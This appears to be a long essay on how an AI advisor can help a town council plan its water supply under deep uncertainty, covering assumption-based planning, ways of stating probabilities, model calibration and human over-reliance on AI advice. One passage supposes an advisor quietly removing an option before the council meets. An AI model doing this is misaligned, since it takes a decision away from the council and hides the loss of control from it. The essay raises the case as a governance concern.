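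These losses came from weeks of fighting, so even a short war can leave a country unprepared for the next one if its factories are slow to replace them. This fits the RAND finding about restocking. CSIS judged that enough weapons remained for any plausible course of the war with Iran, but it was more worried about a later war, especially with China.

The warning-time test favors stockpiling munitions before a war. CSIS estimates that delivery takes two to four years after a contract is signed, and a war may start with much less warning. A government that waits until fighting begins to order more will have to rely on its existing stocks, at least at first. Yet stockpiles are hard to maintain for decades. Ships and aircraft serve visibly for 30 years, while missiles stay in storage until a war starts or they expire, so the armed services often cut munitions to pay for other things.

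*DOD Munitions*, a November 2026 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking production and funding to what it needed. The Army, for instance, increased shell production in response to shortages made worse by aid to allies, rather than on the basis of the total requirement. The auditors warned that simply buying more without a plan could give the Pentagon more of some weapons than it needs while others remain scarce. Cheaper weapons can cover part of a shortage, but they bring other risks. JDAM guided bombs are plentiful and as accurate as Tomahawks, but an aircraft has to fly over enemy territory to drop them.

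### Hedges that weaken the plan and rivals who respond

A hedge can make the failure it prepares for more likely. Dewar and colleagues give the example of meeting a wild animal, where the right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce. Backing away is a hedge that would give a head start if the animal attacked, but it may also provoke the attack. They suggest that planners sometimes keep a hedge secret, or put it off until signposts show that the shaping action is failing.

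In the town's case, buying the desalination site could help or hurt the reservoir plan. Farmers who see that the town has an alternative may accept a lower price for their land. But a regional authority that was going to help pay for the reservoir may conclude that the town no longer needs it. A public body can rarely keep a land purchase secret, so before the council buys the site, the advisor should ask how each interested party would interpret the purchase.

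Rivals also respond to shaping actions. If the town proposes limits on how much water its upstream neighbor can take, the neighbor may rush to apply for more before the limits begin. The council might do better to agree on a temporary freeze on applications before it mentions permanent limits. Timing mattered in the Cold War too. Dewar and colleagues thought that establishing diplomatic relations with Latvia might have helped break up the Soviet Union, but could have been counterproductive if done before serious cracks appeared.

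Buying more missiles has a similar problem, since an enemy can hide its forces or spread them out so that each missile achieves less. The defense think tank CSBA (2023) raised the possibility that the United States will never have enough munitions for an all-encompassing precision campaign against China. An advisor that assumes a fixed list of targets will overstate what additional missiles can do. It should add the enemy's response to the model, then test the purchase again.

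### What a language model can and can't supply

Defining hedges takes more work than any other part of assumption-based planning, and Dewar and colleagues report that businesses find more than six imagined worlds hard to manage. In a few minutes, a language model can describe a world for every assumption and propose dozens of actions for each. It can also role-play how the farmers or the neighboring town might respond.

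Nobody appears to have published a test of how well language models propose shaping or hedging actions. A model's first suggestions for a town may be as generic as the business advice in the study by Romasanta and colleagues. Asking the model for actions that would prevent a particular event, such as one family refusing to sell, should produce more useful suggestions.

Costs are a bigger problem because a language model can easily generate a price for a piece of coastal land without evidence of what the owner would accept. The advisor should leave the cost blank, name someone who could supply it, and calculate the break-even probability for a range of prices. If the hedge looks worthwhile at every plausible price, the council can start negotiating before it has an exact quote.

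The advisor also can't give anyone the authority to act. GAO found that no Pentagon office was responsible for directing and assessing efforts to improve munition stockpiles. Lawrence (2026), in *The military lacks an ‘overarching plan’ to improve munition stockpiles*, reports that Pentagon officials largely agreed with GAO's recommendations. A longer list of possible actions would have done little for them while no office was responsible for directing the work. An advisor should therefore name the person or body that could approve each action it proposes.

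Local people will reject many of the remaining suggestions because of facts the model had no access to. The town engineer may remember that the best coastal site floods every winter, or that the neighboring town's pipes run at a different pressure. The advisor should record the reason beside each rejected action, because a new law or a cheaper pump could make the action possible later.

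## Stating uncertainty without false precision

Before a council pays for a reservoir or a hedge, it will ask its AI advisor how likely the plan is to work. A language model can always reply with a percentage, but the answer has false precision if it is more exact than the evidence allows. An advisor can also make the opposite mistake and qualify its answer so heavily that nobody can act on it or check it later.

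### Three answers to one question

Suppose demand grows by 10 percent by 2050, so the reservoir is large enough if the river's flow falls by no more than 12.7 percent. Three hydrologists each describe the change in flow with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its mean is the hydrologist's best estimate, and its standard deviation measures the spread around that estimate. The second hydrologist expects a fall of 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The distance from her estimate to the limit, in standard deviations, is

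(12.7 − 5) / 10 = 0.77

About 78 percent of a normal distribution lies on the safe side of that point, so she gives the reservoir a 78 percent chance of being enough. The same calculation for all three gives:

| View | Mean change in flow | Standard deviation | Reservoir is enough | Desalination is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable river | 0% | 8 points | 94% | Over 99% |
| Mild drying | −5% | 10 points | 78% | 97% |
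| Strong drying | −12% | 10 points | 53% | 88% |

A competent hydrologist could defend any of these views. The first might rest on a century of records, the second on climate models and the third on two recent dry decades.

If the advisor averaged the three figures and reported 75 percent, it would be treating the views as equally credible, which nobody has claimed. The council could put that single figure straight into a cost calculation, but if a fourth hydrologist joined and agreed with the third, the average would drop to 69 percent without any new evidence about the river.

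A range of 53 to 94 percent shows how much the hydrologists disagree, but not why, and many readers will assume that the truth is near the middle. Listing the three views with their reasons lets the council question each one, but the list takes longer to read, and each faction can pick the figure it likes.

Or the advisor could report only that the plan works if the flow falls by no more than 12.7 percent. All three hydrologists can accept this, but it leaves open how likely a larger fall is. The limit can also be falsely precise, because it drops to 10.6 percent if the reservoir turns out to supply 123 units at today's flow instead of 126.

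### The case against forecasting

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that under deep uncertainty, predictions "can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions." One reason, according to Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert*, is that each side embraces the predictions that suit it, which leads to gridlock. In the town, supporters of the reservoir would quote 94 percent, opponents would quote 53 percent, and the council would end up arguing about which hydrologists to believe.

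The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticizes "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. He thinks researchers are tempted to make such predictions because other scientists reward strong findings and the public rewards simple answers. In one variety, "dueling certitudes", analysts start from different assumptions and reach contradictory predictions, each stated as if it were certain.

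An example shows how easily this happens. Suppose the town raised its water price last year and daily use per household fell from 100 gallons to 90. In a neighboring town that kept its price the same, use fell from 110 to 104. To find the effect of the price, an analyst has to assume what use would have been without the rise:

| Assumption | Use without the price rise | Effect of the price |
|---|---|---|
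| The same as the year before | 100 gallons | A cut of 10 |
| The same as in the neighboring town | 104 gallons | A cut of 14 |
| The same change as in the neighboring town | 94 gallons | A cut of 4 |

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes these three assumptions as conventional in policy research, usually contradictory, and possibly all wrong. An analyst can relax an assumption by letting it be off by a stated amount. If the two towns' trends could have differed by up to 3 gallons, the estimate in the last row becomes a cut of 1 to 7 gallons. This range is less exact, but more people can accept it.

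A central forecast also becomes less representative as the number of uncertain quantities grows. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that with 15 independent, normally distributed quantities, there is about an even chance that at least one ends up more than two standard deviations from its mean. Energy models have been wrong in both directions. Solar panels and batteries repeatedly improved faster than expected, while hydrogen and carbon capture feature prominently in projections that only partly represent what it takes to build them.

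Elder and colleagues want modelers to report why something happens instead of how much of it will happen. For the town, the advisor would explain that the reservoir fails in dry futures because all its water comes from the river. People who have never seen the model can check that explanation.

### The case for stating probabilities

Critics of this position reply that every decision implies probabilities, even if nobody states them. A council that turns down desalination is treating a large fall in flow as fairly unlikely. Heal and Millner (2017) describe the classic argument, from the statistician Leonard Savage. He proved that people who obey certain rules of consistency should choose as if they had assigned a probability to every possibility and were maximizing expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by those probabilities. This applies even to questions without past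 data, such as whether there is life elsewhere in the universe.

Experiments have largely refuted Savage's theory as a description of how people behave, and later theorists have challenged it as a standard for decisions under deep uncertainty. A single choice also reveals only a range of probabilities. If the town buys a hedge that breaks even at a 44 percent probability, it is acting as if the chance of needing the plant is above 44 percent, but that could mean 50 or 90 percent.

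A more damaging objection is that robustness analysis may rely on probabilities without stating them. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?* that counting the futures in which a plan works requires a measure over futures that behaves like a uniform probability distribution. A council that prefers the plan that works in the larger share of futures is using those shares as probabilities, even if its analysts insist that they are not.

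*Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* (Quinn et al., 2020) shows that the choice of which futures to model affects the results. Quinn and colleagues studied part of the Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of rights-holders compete for water, and built four collections of futures. One centered on recent history, one followed climate projections, one followed reconstructions of ancient river flows, and one spanned all of these. The rankings of which users were most robust changed from one collection to another, as did the factors that seemed to matter most. Analysts who treated a single collection as neutral would have given different advice depending on which one they used.

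The objection has little force against a condition such as "the flow falls by no more than 12.7 percent", because the advisor can calculate it without choosing a range of futures. But the council still has to decide how seriously to take a larger fall, and good forecasters might help with that.

### What forecasters lose by rounding

Many foreign policy analysts prefer words to numbers because they think world politics is too complex for finer distinctions. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this belief with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts answered 380 questions about events such as elections and nuclear tests.

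They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 60 percent scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. They then rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category and measured how much worse the scores became:

| Rounded to | All forecasters, average loss | Superforecasters, average loss | Superforecasters, median loss |
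|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories, as in "we judge that" | 31% | 562% | 142% |
| Three categories, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 12% | 236% | 55% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40% | 10% |
| Seven categories from the official US list of words | 0.7% | 6% | 1.7% |

Superforecasters are the top 2 percent of forecasters each year. Their losses from rounding look enormous partly because their errors were tiny to begin with. If an event occurs, a forecast of 95 percent has a squared error of 0.0025. Rounding the forecast to 75 percent raises that to 0.0625, 25 times as large.

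Sorting the forecasts into two or three categories lost useful information, even when the forecasters were untrained and worked alone. With seven categories, though, the typical forecaster lost very little, so an advisor has no reason to tell a council "78 percent" when its source is an ordinary guess. About three-quarters of the original forecasts were multiples of five.

The study can't settle the argument about 2050 because its forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the question closed, and none covered several years. More skilled forecasters can see further ahead. Tetlock's *How much better can we get* reports that teams of superforecasters predicted events 400 days away as accurately as regular forecasters predicted events 150 days away. However, 400 days is still short compared with the life of a reservoir.

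### Keeping several sets of probabilities

The town can keep all three hydrologists' distributions and see what each implies, instead of settling on a single probability or using none. Philosophers call this approach imprecise probability and sometimes compare it to a committee whose members each hold definite opinions.

Suppose again that desalination costs $10 million more than the reservoir. The average cost of each plan, including shortages in 2050, depends on how much a missing unit of water costs the town:

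| View | Reservoir, $1 million a unit | Desalination, $1 million a unit | Reservoir, $5 million a unit | Desalination, $5 million a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable river | $0.2 million | $10.0 million | $1.2 million | $10.0 million |
| Mild drying | $1.6 million | $10.1 million | $8.0 million | $10.6 million |
| Strong drying | $4.6 million | $10.6 million | $23.0 million | $13.1 million |

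At $1 million a unit, the reservoir is cheaper on average under every view. The hydrologists put its chance of success anywhere from 53 to 94 percent, but their disagreement doesn't affect the choice. It starts to matter at about $2.5 million a unit, where desalination becomes cheaper under the strong-drying view.

At $5 million a unit, the council needs a rule for combining the views. If it gives them equal weight, the reservoir is slightly cheaper than desalination, at $10.7 million against $11.2 million. If it judges each plan by its least favorable view, desalination is far cheaper, at $13.1 million against $23.0 million. Chambers and Melkonyan (2016), in *Ambiguity, Reasoned Determination, and Climate-Change Policy*, found that different rules can lead to opposite recommendations on climate policy, even among people who agree on attitudes to risk, on how much the future counts and on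 how ambiguous the evidence is. An advisor that uses such a rule should name it and show the result under at least one other.

Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a deeper objection, which they trace to Savage, that anyone who assigns weights to the views has in effect chosen a single probability. If the town weighted its three hydrologists equally, for example, it would arrive at 75 percent. Defenders reply that the evidence may be too thin to support any exact figure, so the views are not rival guesses at one correct probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive readers will find this reply. It also fits awkwardly with planners' habit of calling probabilities "unknown", which implies that a correct one exists.

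Analysts can assign probabilities to some uncertainties but not others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertain quantities inside each climate-economy model but assigns no probabilities to the models themselves. It then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across models. This approach suits cases where experts can estimate the quantities in each model but can't agree on which model is right.

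Like computed futures, sets of probabilities cover only the possibilities that somebody has listed. Dominitz and Manski propose giving each listed possibility a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, according to how firmly it belongs on the list, and setting bounds on how bad an unlisted possibility could be. These degrees don't have to add up to one, so a planner can take one possibility more seriously without taking another less seriously. Dominitz and Manski have not yet tested whether decision-makers find this useful.

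The best form of report depends on the evidence and on what the council has to decide:

| Form | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One number | There are many similar past cases | The share of pumps that break down each year |
| A range | Every value in it leads to the same choice | The cost of a permit that the town will need anyway |
| Separate views | The choice changes from one view to another | The river's flow, if shortages are expensive |
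| A condition | People can't agree on probabilities, or want to test their own | The fall in flow at which the reservoir becomes too small |

An advisor can combine these. It makes sense to begin with the condition, which is the least disputed, and add the separate views if the choice depends on them.

### What models know about their own ignorance

An advisor that supplies its own probabilities should at least know when it is guessing. Current models differ widely in this. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test that lets models decline to answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but at maximum effort it guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In late October the rate was 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11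 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models each fail to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly. If one answers wrongly on 59 percent of those 40 and declines the rest, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times. If the other answers wrongly on only 4 percent, it gives about two wrong answers. A buyer who looks only at overall rankings could miss this difference. The latest version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10 percent and avoiding wrong guesses a weight of 5 percent.

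These questions have known answers, so the test shows whether a model indicates when it lacks a fact. Estimating the odds of something nobody knows is a different skill, which depends on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated advisor gives each of 100 plans a 70 percent chance of success, about 70 succeed.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with people on gambling tasks. In one task, players saw ten boxes in two colors, bet on which color hid a coin, and chose how much to stake. The models almost always picked the likelier color, which people often failed to do. But people bet much more when the odds improved from 6:4 to 9:1, while OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90 percent whatever the odds. A statistical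 model fitted to the choices suggested that all five models overestimated the chance of likely events and underestimated the chance of unlikely ones more than people did.

Large stakes make sense in a game with many rounds because they earn the most points on average. But a town has only one water supply, so its advisor has to treat a 60 percent chance very differently from a 90 percent one. Newer models may do better at this, and a council can easily check by giving its advisor the same plan with different odds to see whether its advice changes.

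Long-range calibration matters most here, but nobody can yet measure it in language models, because none has existed long enough for a 20-year forecast to come due. Testing a model on old questions doesn't solve the problem, because its training data probably includes the outcomes. A good record on questions that settle within months is useful, but it is weak evidence that a model can forecast the river in 2050.

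The Artificial Analysis Decision Index includes a test of whether a model's decision holds when someone rewords the options or negates the question. The council can already run a simple check of this kind by asking the advisor for the chance that the reservoir will be enough and, in a new conversation, for the chance that it won't. If the answers are 80 and 40 percent, the advisor's figures are not reliable enough to use.

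### DeLLMa: probabilities supplied by a language model

DeLLMa, by Liu and colleagues, hands most of the decision to the language model. It works in four steps:

1. The model lists the unknown factors that affect the user's goal, with a few plausible values for each.
2. It rates each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a program turns these words into probabilities.
3. It ranks combinations of actions and futures by how well they serve the goal, and the program turns the rankings into a utility for each combination.
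4. The program calculates the expected utility of each action and picks the highest.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on choosing which of several fruits to plant in California, using a 2021 government report, and which stock to buy for December 2023. Its most accurate version picked the best fruit in 73 percent of problems and the best stock in 64 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model of the time, scored 33 and 35 percent when asked directly. Models asked directly tended to repeat the tone of their source material and to leave out other possible outcomes.

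The gain over direct questions is large, but the test is narrower than it seems. The 120 fruit problems are all the combinations of two or more fruits from the same seven, and all concern one harvest. The most profitable fruit appears in 63 of them, so a method that picked it whenever it appeared would score at least 52 percent. The stock problems cover a single month. A lucky judgment about one fruit or one company could therefore decide dozens of problems.

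For two of the three models, most of the benefit seems to have come from laying out the futures and comparing actions in each, rather than from the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues assigned equal probabilities to every value, in a version that used fewer samples, GPT-4's score fell from 60.0 to 58.3 percent and Gemini 1.5's from 47.5 to 45.8, a loss of two problems each. Claude 3's score fell further, from 40.8 to 32.5 percent.

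The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, with an average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies of about 6 percentage points for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, and 14 for Claude 3. But they covered only the coming season, so the results may not hold for forecasts decades ahead.

DeLLMa also treats the unknown factors as independent, to keep the calculation simple. In the town, a dry climate could both reduce the river's flow and make people water their gardens more, so the two problems would tend to occur together. Multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of both.

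DeLLMa's format is still useful to an advisor because it shows the factors, probabilities and utilities behind a recommendation. The council can run the calculation once for each of the three hydrologists, using their probabilities in place of the model's. If the same plan comes out best each time, the council doesn't need to put much trust in any of the forecasts.

### How readers take words and numbers

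In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would topple Fidel Castro at about 30 percent. According to Friedman and colleagues, the Chiefs' written report to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favorable.

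Other phrases are just as elastic. Tetlock lists the probabilities that go with some of them:

| Phrase | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| "It could happen" | 2% | 56% |
| "It's a real possibility" | 22% | 89% |
| "Risky" | 11% | 83% |
| "It's probable" | 55% | 90% |
| "Slam dunk" | 95% | 100% |

Defining likelihood words for readers helps only a little. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a probability range for each of its likelihood words. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and colleagues found that readers in 24 countries still interpreted the words as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the range appeared beside the word in the sentence, so an advisor that writes "likely" should give the probability range beside the word.

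*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Admitting uncertainty reduced trust, as officials sometimes worry it will, but only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A numerical range did little harm. The experiments concerned present facts, such as the number of unemployed people, so people might react differently to forecasts.

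*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested another fear about numbers, that they make a guess look rigorous and encourage recklessness. In its survey experiments, national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating. Numbers may therefore be safer for a report's readers than for its writers, which is a reason to check where an advisor's figures came from.

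A probability also doesn't show how good the evidence for it is. Most people would give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads and would be very confident in that figure. The strong-drying hydrologist gives the reservoir almost the same chance, but a few more dry years could change her estimate a lot. Intelligence analysts often confuse probability with confidence in the evidence by writing "high confidence" where readers need a probability. An advisor should state the probability, then say in a separate sentence what evidence it rests on and what could change it.

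### Hedging that says nothing

An advisor trained to be careful may write that "climate change could affect the reservoir's ability to meet future demand." This is true whether the river dries up or floods, so it gives the council no reason to do anything. The advisor can test such a sentence by asking what would make it wrong. If nothing could, the advisor should replace or cut it.

Vague forecasts are also hard to learn from. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two common excuses from forecasters whose predictions have not come true: that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Both excuses are harder to use for a forecaster who gave a date and a probability. Over many questions, a scorekeeper can also compare the accuracy of rival forecasters who do this, which puts pressure on the less accurate one to reconsider.

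An advisor can also be vague by considering too many futures. Dominitz and Manski call the failure to use credible information "nihilism", the opposite of incredible certitude. Analysts who include unrealistic possibilities can no longer rule out options that they should. For example, the desalination plan supplies more water than the reservoir unless the river's flow rises by more than 42.9 percent. If the advisor includes a 50 percent rise, which no hydrologist thinks possible, it can no longer say that desalination always supplies more.

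A low guessing rate has the same weakness as a measure of quality, because a model could reach zero by declining every question. A council should ask how much its advisor can usefully say as well as how often it is wrong. For the reservoir, a useful answer fits in a few sentences:

> At 10 percent growth, the reservoir is large enough unless the river's flow falls by more than about 13 percent. Three hydrologists put the chance that it is large enough at roughly 95, 80 and 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether the recent dry years will continue. If each missing unit of water costs the town less than about $2.5 million, the reservoir is cheaper on average under all three estimates. These figures don't account for losing the right to take water from the river.

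## Reporting assumptions so that decision-makers use them

In August 2002, planners at US Central Command, the military headquarters responsible for the Middle East, wrote down their assumptions about a war in Iraq in briefing slides, including one titled "Key Planning Assumptions". According to the National Security Archive's *TOP SECRET POLO STEP*, which published the declassified slides in 2007, the planners assumed that a credible provisional government would be in place by the day of the invasion, that Iraqi troops would stay in their garrisons instead of fighting, and that the regime had weapons of mass destruction. On another slide, they projected that only 5,000 US troops would remain in Iraq by December 2006.

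The United States invaded in March 2003. Iraq had no such weapons. Its army and police largely dispersed, looters wrecked much of the infrastructure that had survived the fighting, and an insurgency began almost immediately. *After Saddam*, a RAND study for the US Army, was written when more than 100,000 American troops looked likely to stay for the foreseeable future.

The slides come from an interim version of the plan, and the final version used a larger invasion force. But officials remained optimistic about the aftermath and hoped to reduce the American presence to two divisions, or 30,000 to 40,000 troops, by the fall of 2003.

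### Why the list changed so little

The RAND researchers thought the assumptions about postwar Iraq were no less reasonable than several more pessimistic sets. The problem was that nobody seriously challenged the chosen assumptions, and planners prepared for only one course of events, even though the Army's chief of staff told Congress that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers, and a 1999 war game that assumed 400,000 troops had still ended badly.

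Part of the explanation is that few people could see the plan. One slide described the work as "limited to a very small group". Timing also mattered, because once the government had decided to intervene, officials may have seen doubts about the occupation as attempts to obstruct it.

Military doctrine made subordinate commanders less likely to challenge the assumptions of higher headquarters. *The Joker Is Wild* (Marshall, 2011) quotes the rule that subordinate commanders treat those assumptions as true unless they have proof to the contrary. Under the same rule, they should challenge assumptions that seem unrealistic, but doing so takes some confidence.

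No one was responsible for the assumption that Iraqi police would keep order, either. General Franks, who led Central Command, wanted to handle the war and leave the postwar period to his civilian superiors, who expected Iraqis to provide security. RAND's researchers thought the biggest planning failure was not assigning responsibility and resources for security. The government had detailed plans for only one postwar problem, a humanitarian emergency, which never happened.

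A list of assumptions like Central Command's is more useful when each assumption comes with the event that would break it, the action that would follow and the person who would take that action. Without these, the list doesn't commit anyone to act. Marshall, a retired general, similarly proposes that staff rate each assumption on six scales, including how likely it is to hold and how badly the plan would suffer if it failed. They would also link each assumption to a decision and prepare alternative plans for the important ones. In an evacuation, for example, staff who assume that civilians can reach the collection points would have to work out in advance what to do if they can't.

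Six ratings for each of the 23 assumptions in the Army 21 search would make 138, far more than most leaders would read. An AI advisor could keep the full table for the planners and show the council only the results that affect its decision.

Better reporting might not have changed the outcome in Iraq, because senior officials went ahead despite hearing several warnings. RAND's 2005 study became public only after press reports and pressure from Congress, according to the Center for Public Integrity. An advisor that makes an assumption harder to overlook still can't make leaders reconsider a decision they have already made.

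### How many assumptions to show, and in what order

Dewar and colleagues thought that missing an assumption in one round of planning mattered less than failing to spend time on the most important ones already found. This is an argument for giving planners a complete list and decision-makers a short one. A list of three assumptions fits on one page, with room for a signpost and a hedge beside each.

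People don't necessarily check a recommendation just because it is short. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), experiment participants read AI recommendations of about 200 words with three requirements displayed beside them. Some recommendations broke a requirement, for example by involving a two-week wait for a lock that the user needed within a week. Participants who simply received the recommendation accepted 39 percent of the flawed ones unchanged. Even a short page should therefore state where the plan fails, so that readers don't have to work it out.

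An advisor can order the list by each assumption's influence on the recommendation. *Visible Reasoning* (2026) describes an interface that ranks an AI system's sources of information this way and lets the user exclude one and run the analysis again. In an early evaluation, 92 percent of 50 participants approved of it. The developers work for Amazon Web Services, and approval is weak evidence that the interface improves decisions. But the same control would suit assumptions. A council member could switch off "the farmers will sell their land" and see what happens to the plan.

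For the town, ordering assumptions by how soon the council might have to act may be more useful. The council has argued mostly about the river in 2050, but the assumption that the present supply will last until 2035 belongs higher on the list. That assumption has had less attention, and its margin is much smaller than the reservoir's 12.7 percent. The town already uses 100 of its 105 units, so a 4.8 percent fall in flow would cause a shortage even if demand didn't grow.

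### Who may leave an assumption out

In their 1993 RAND report, Dewar and colleagues have planners look for everything that could threaten the plan and recommend actions, while leaders decide which actions to take. A planner who drops an important assumption without telling the leaders has made part of their decision for them, so the report requires the leaders' authority to drop one.

Leaders can also have bad reasons for dropping an assumption. In the 1920s the US Army's bureaucracy restricted the study of tank warfare, and the work survived only through the political skill of a few officers. Dewar and colleagues hoped that a list drawn up without regard to politics would give responsible critics a way to make their case. The advisor should therefore record who approved each omission and why, and keep the item on the full list.

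When a named person signs, it is also harder to blame the software. Duke CE's *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment* suggests that leaders hand difficult decisions to algorithms partly to protect their careers, since they can blame the vendor for an algorithm's mistakes.

An advisor that chooses which assumptions and options people see has power that votes don't reveal. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, describe three ways in which people can lose control of collective decisions: fewer people take part, AI systems gain a say, or AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide. Their model uses decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can together settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to do so.

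Suppose the town council has five members and decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten such groups. The three ways of losing control would look like this:

| Change | Minimal decisive coalitions |
|---|---|
| None | Any three of five members (10 groups) |
| The council hands the decision to a committee of three | Any two of three members (3 groups) |
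| The council builds only what the advisor endorses | Any three of five members plus the advisor (10 groups) |
| The advisor removes desalination from the options before the meeting | Any three of five members (10 groups) |

The last row is identical to the first, although the council can no longer choose desalination. Someone who looked only at the voting rules would see no change, so the council also needs a record of what the advisor removed before the meeting.

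Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the number, size and membership of decisive coalitions over time, because each change may look minor on its own. At the extreme, one minimal coalition would decide everything. They also want organizations to check whether they could restore human decision-making after losing it. The town could test this by having its staff draft a list of assumptions without the advisor once a year. The model is theoretical, so it shows how people could lose control but doesn't measure how often they have.

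### Asking for people's judgment first

According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), over-reliance usually means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or handing it a decision it should not make. Fluent writing encourages this because it sounds as if the writer understands the subject. An intelligence analyst may give such text too much weight, and one who is short of time may accept it without checking. Reviewers then have to judge an argument that no colleague has thought through. An AI advisor should mark which parts of a report it wrote and keep the instructions that produced them.

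Under deep uncertainty, "I don't know" is often the right answer, and AI advice seems to discourage it. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to give a judgment 35 percent of the time without advice, but only 1 percent of the time with AI advice. Paying participants for correct answers raised the rate with advice to 7 percent. It also made them more willing to override the advice, which improved their accuracy.

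A council can reduce this pressure by having each member write down a judgment before seeing the recommendation. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick reactions so that people think a question through. Members should be allowed to answer "I can't tell yet."

People who judge first still move a long way toward the advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then made a final forecast:

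Final forecast = (1 − w) × first forecast + w × advice

The weight w was 0.65 for a company's AI system and 0.55 for a human expert. At these weights, a council member who expected the river's flow to fall by 5 percent would revise her estimate to 11.5 percent if the AI advisor suggested 15, and to 10.5 percent if a human expert did. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.42 to 0.79 for the AI and 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert, overlap so much that the experiment doesn't establish that people trust the AI more.

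Judging first has its own drawback. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research showing that people often discount advice far from their first judgment and more readily accept advice that fits what they already believed. A council member who has written "the river is stable" may therefore dismiss a good warning. Asking members to also write down what evidence would change their minds could help, since the advisor can then look for it.

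Explanations and warnings are weaker remedies for over-reliance than they seem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Citing sources was associated with less over-reliance. Another experiment, with 400 participants, tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some cases but generally didn't help people tell when to trust the AI. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

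A source beside each assumption is therefore more useful to the town than a general notice that AI can make mistakes, because a council member can check the assumption herself, for example by looking up the river gauge's records.

These results may not carry over fully to planning. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) points out that most research on how people rely on language models uses questions with objective answers, while many real decisions involve trade-offs without a clear answer. When a council votes on a water supply, for example, nobody can yet score its choice as correct.

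### Questions and statements

An advisor can write "The plan assumes that the farmers will sell their land" or ask "Will the farmers sell?" Questions seem more respectful of the council's judgment, and they can uncover facts that no document contains. But answering questions can make people less careful.

Zheng and colleagues randomly assigned 180 people to an assistant that either answered at once or first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a car. One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and each of the others broke one:

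| Result | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Both groups accepted correct recommendations more often than flawed ones, by similar margins of 22 and 24 percentage points. The questions apparently made people more accepting in general rather than worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. This may be a fair trade for a purchase that the buyer can return, but a council that accepts a flawed plan for a reservoir may have to live with it for decades.

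Among people who had answered questions, 60 percent accepted a recommendation when its error was in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43 percent when the error was elsewhere. They may have felt that the assistant had already dealt with that subject. The recommendations also followed people's stated preferences, so the better fit could explain some of the extra acceptance.

If the advisor has asked the council about watering bans, the report should be especially careful in what it says about shortages. The advisor can also ask questions after giving its answer. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which people became better at spotting an AI's flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about its claims.

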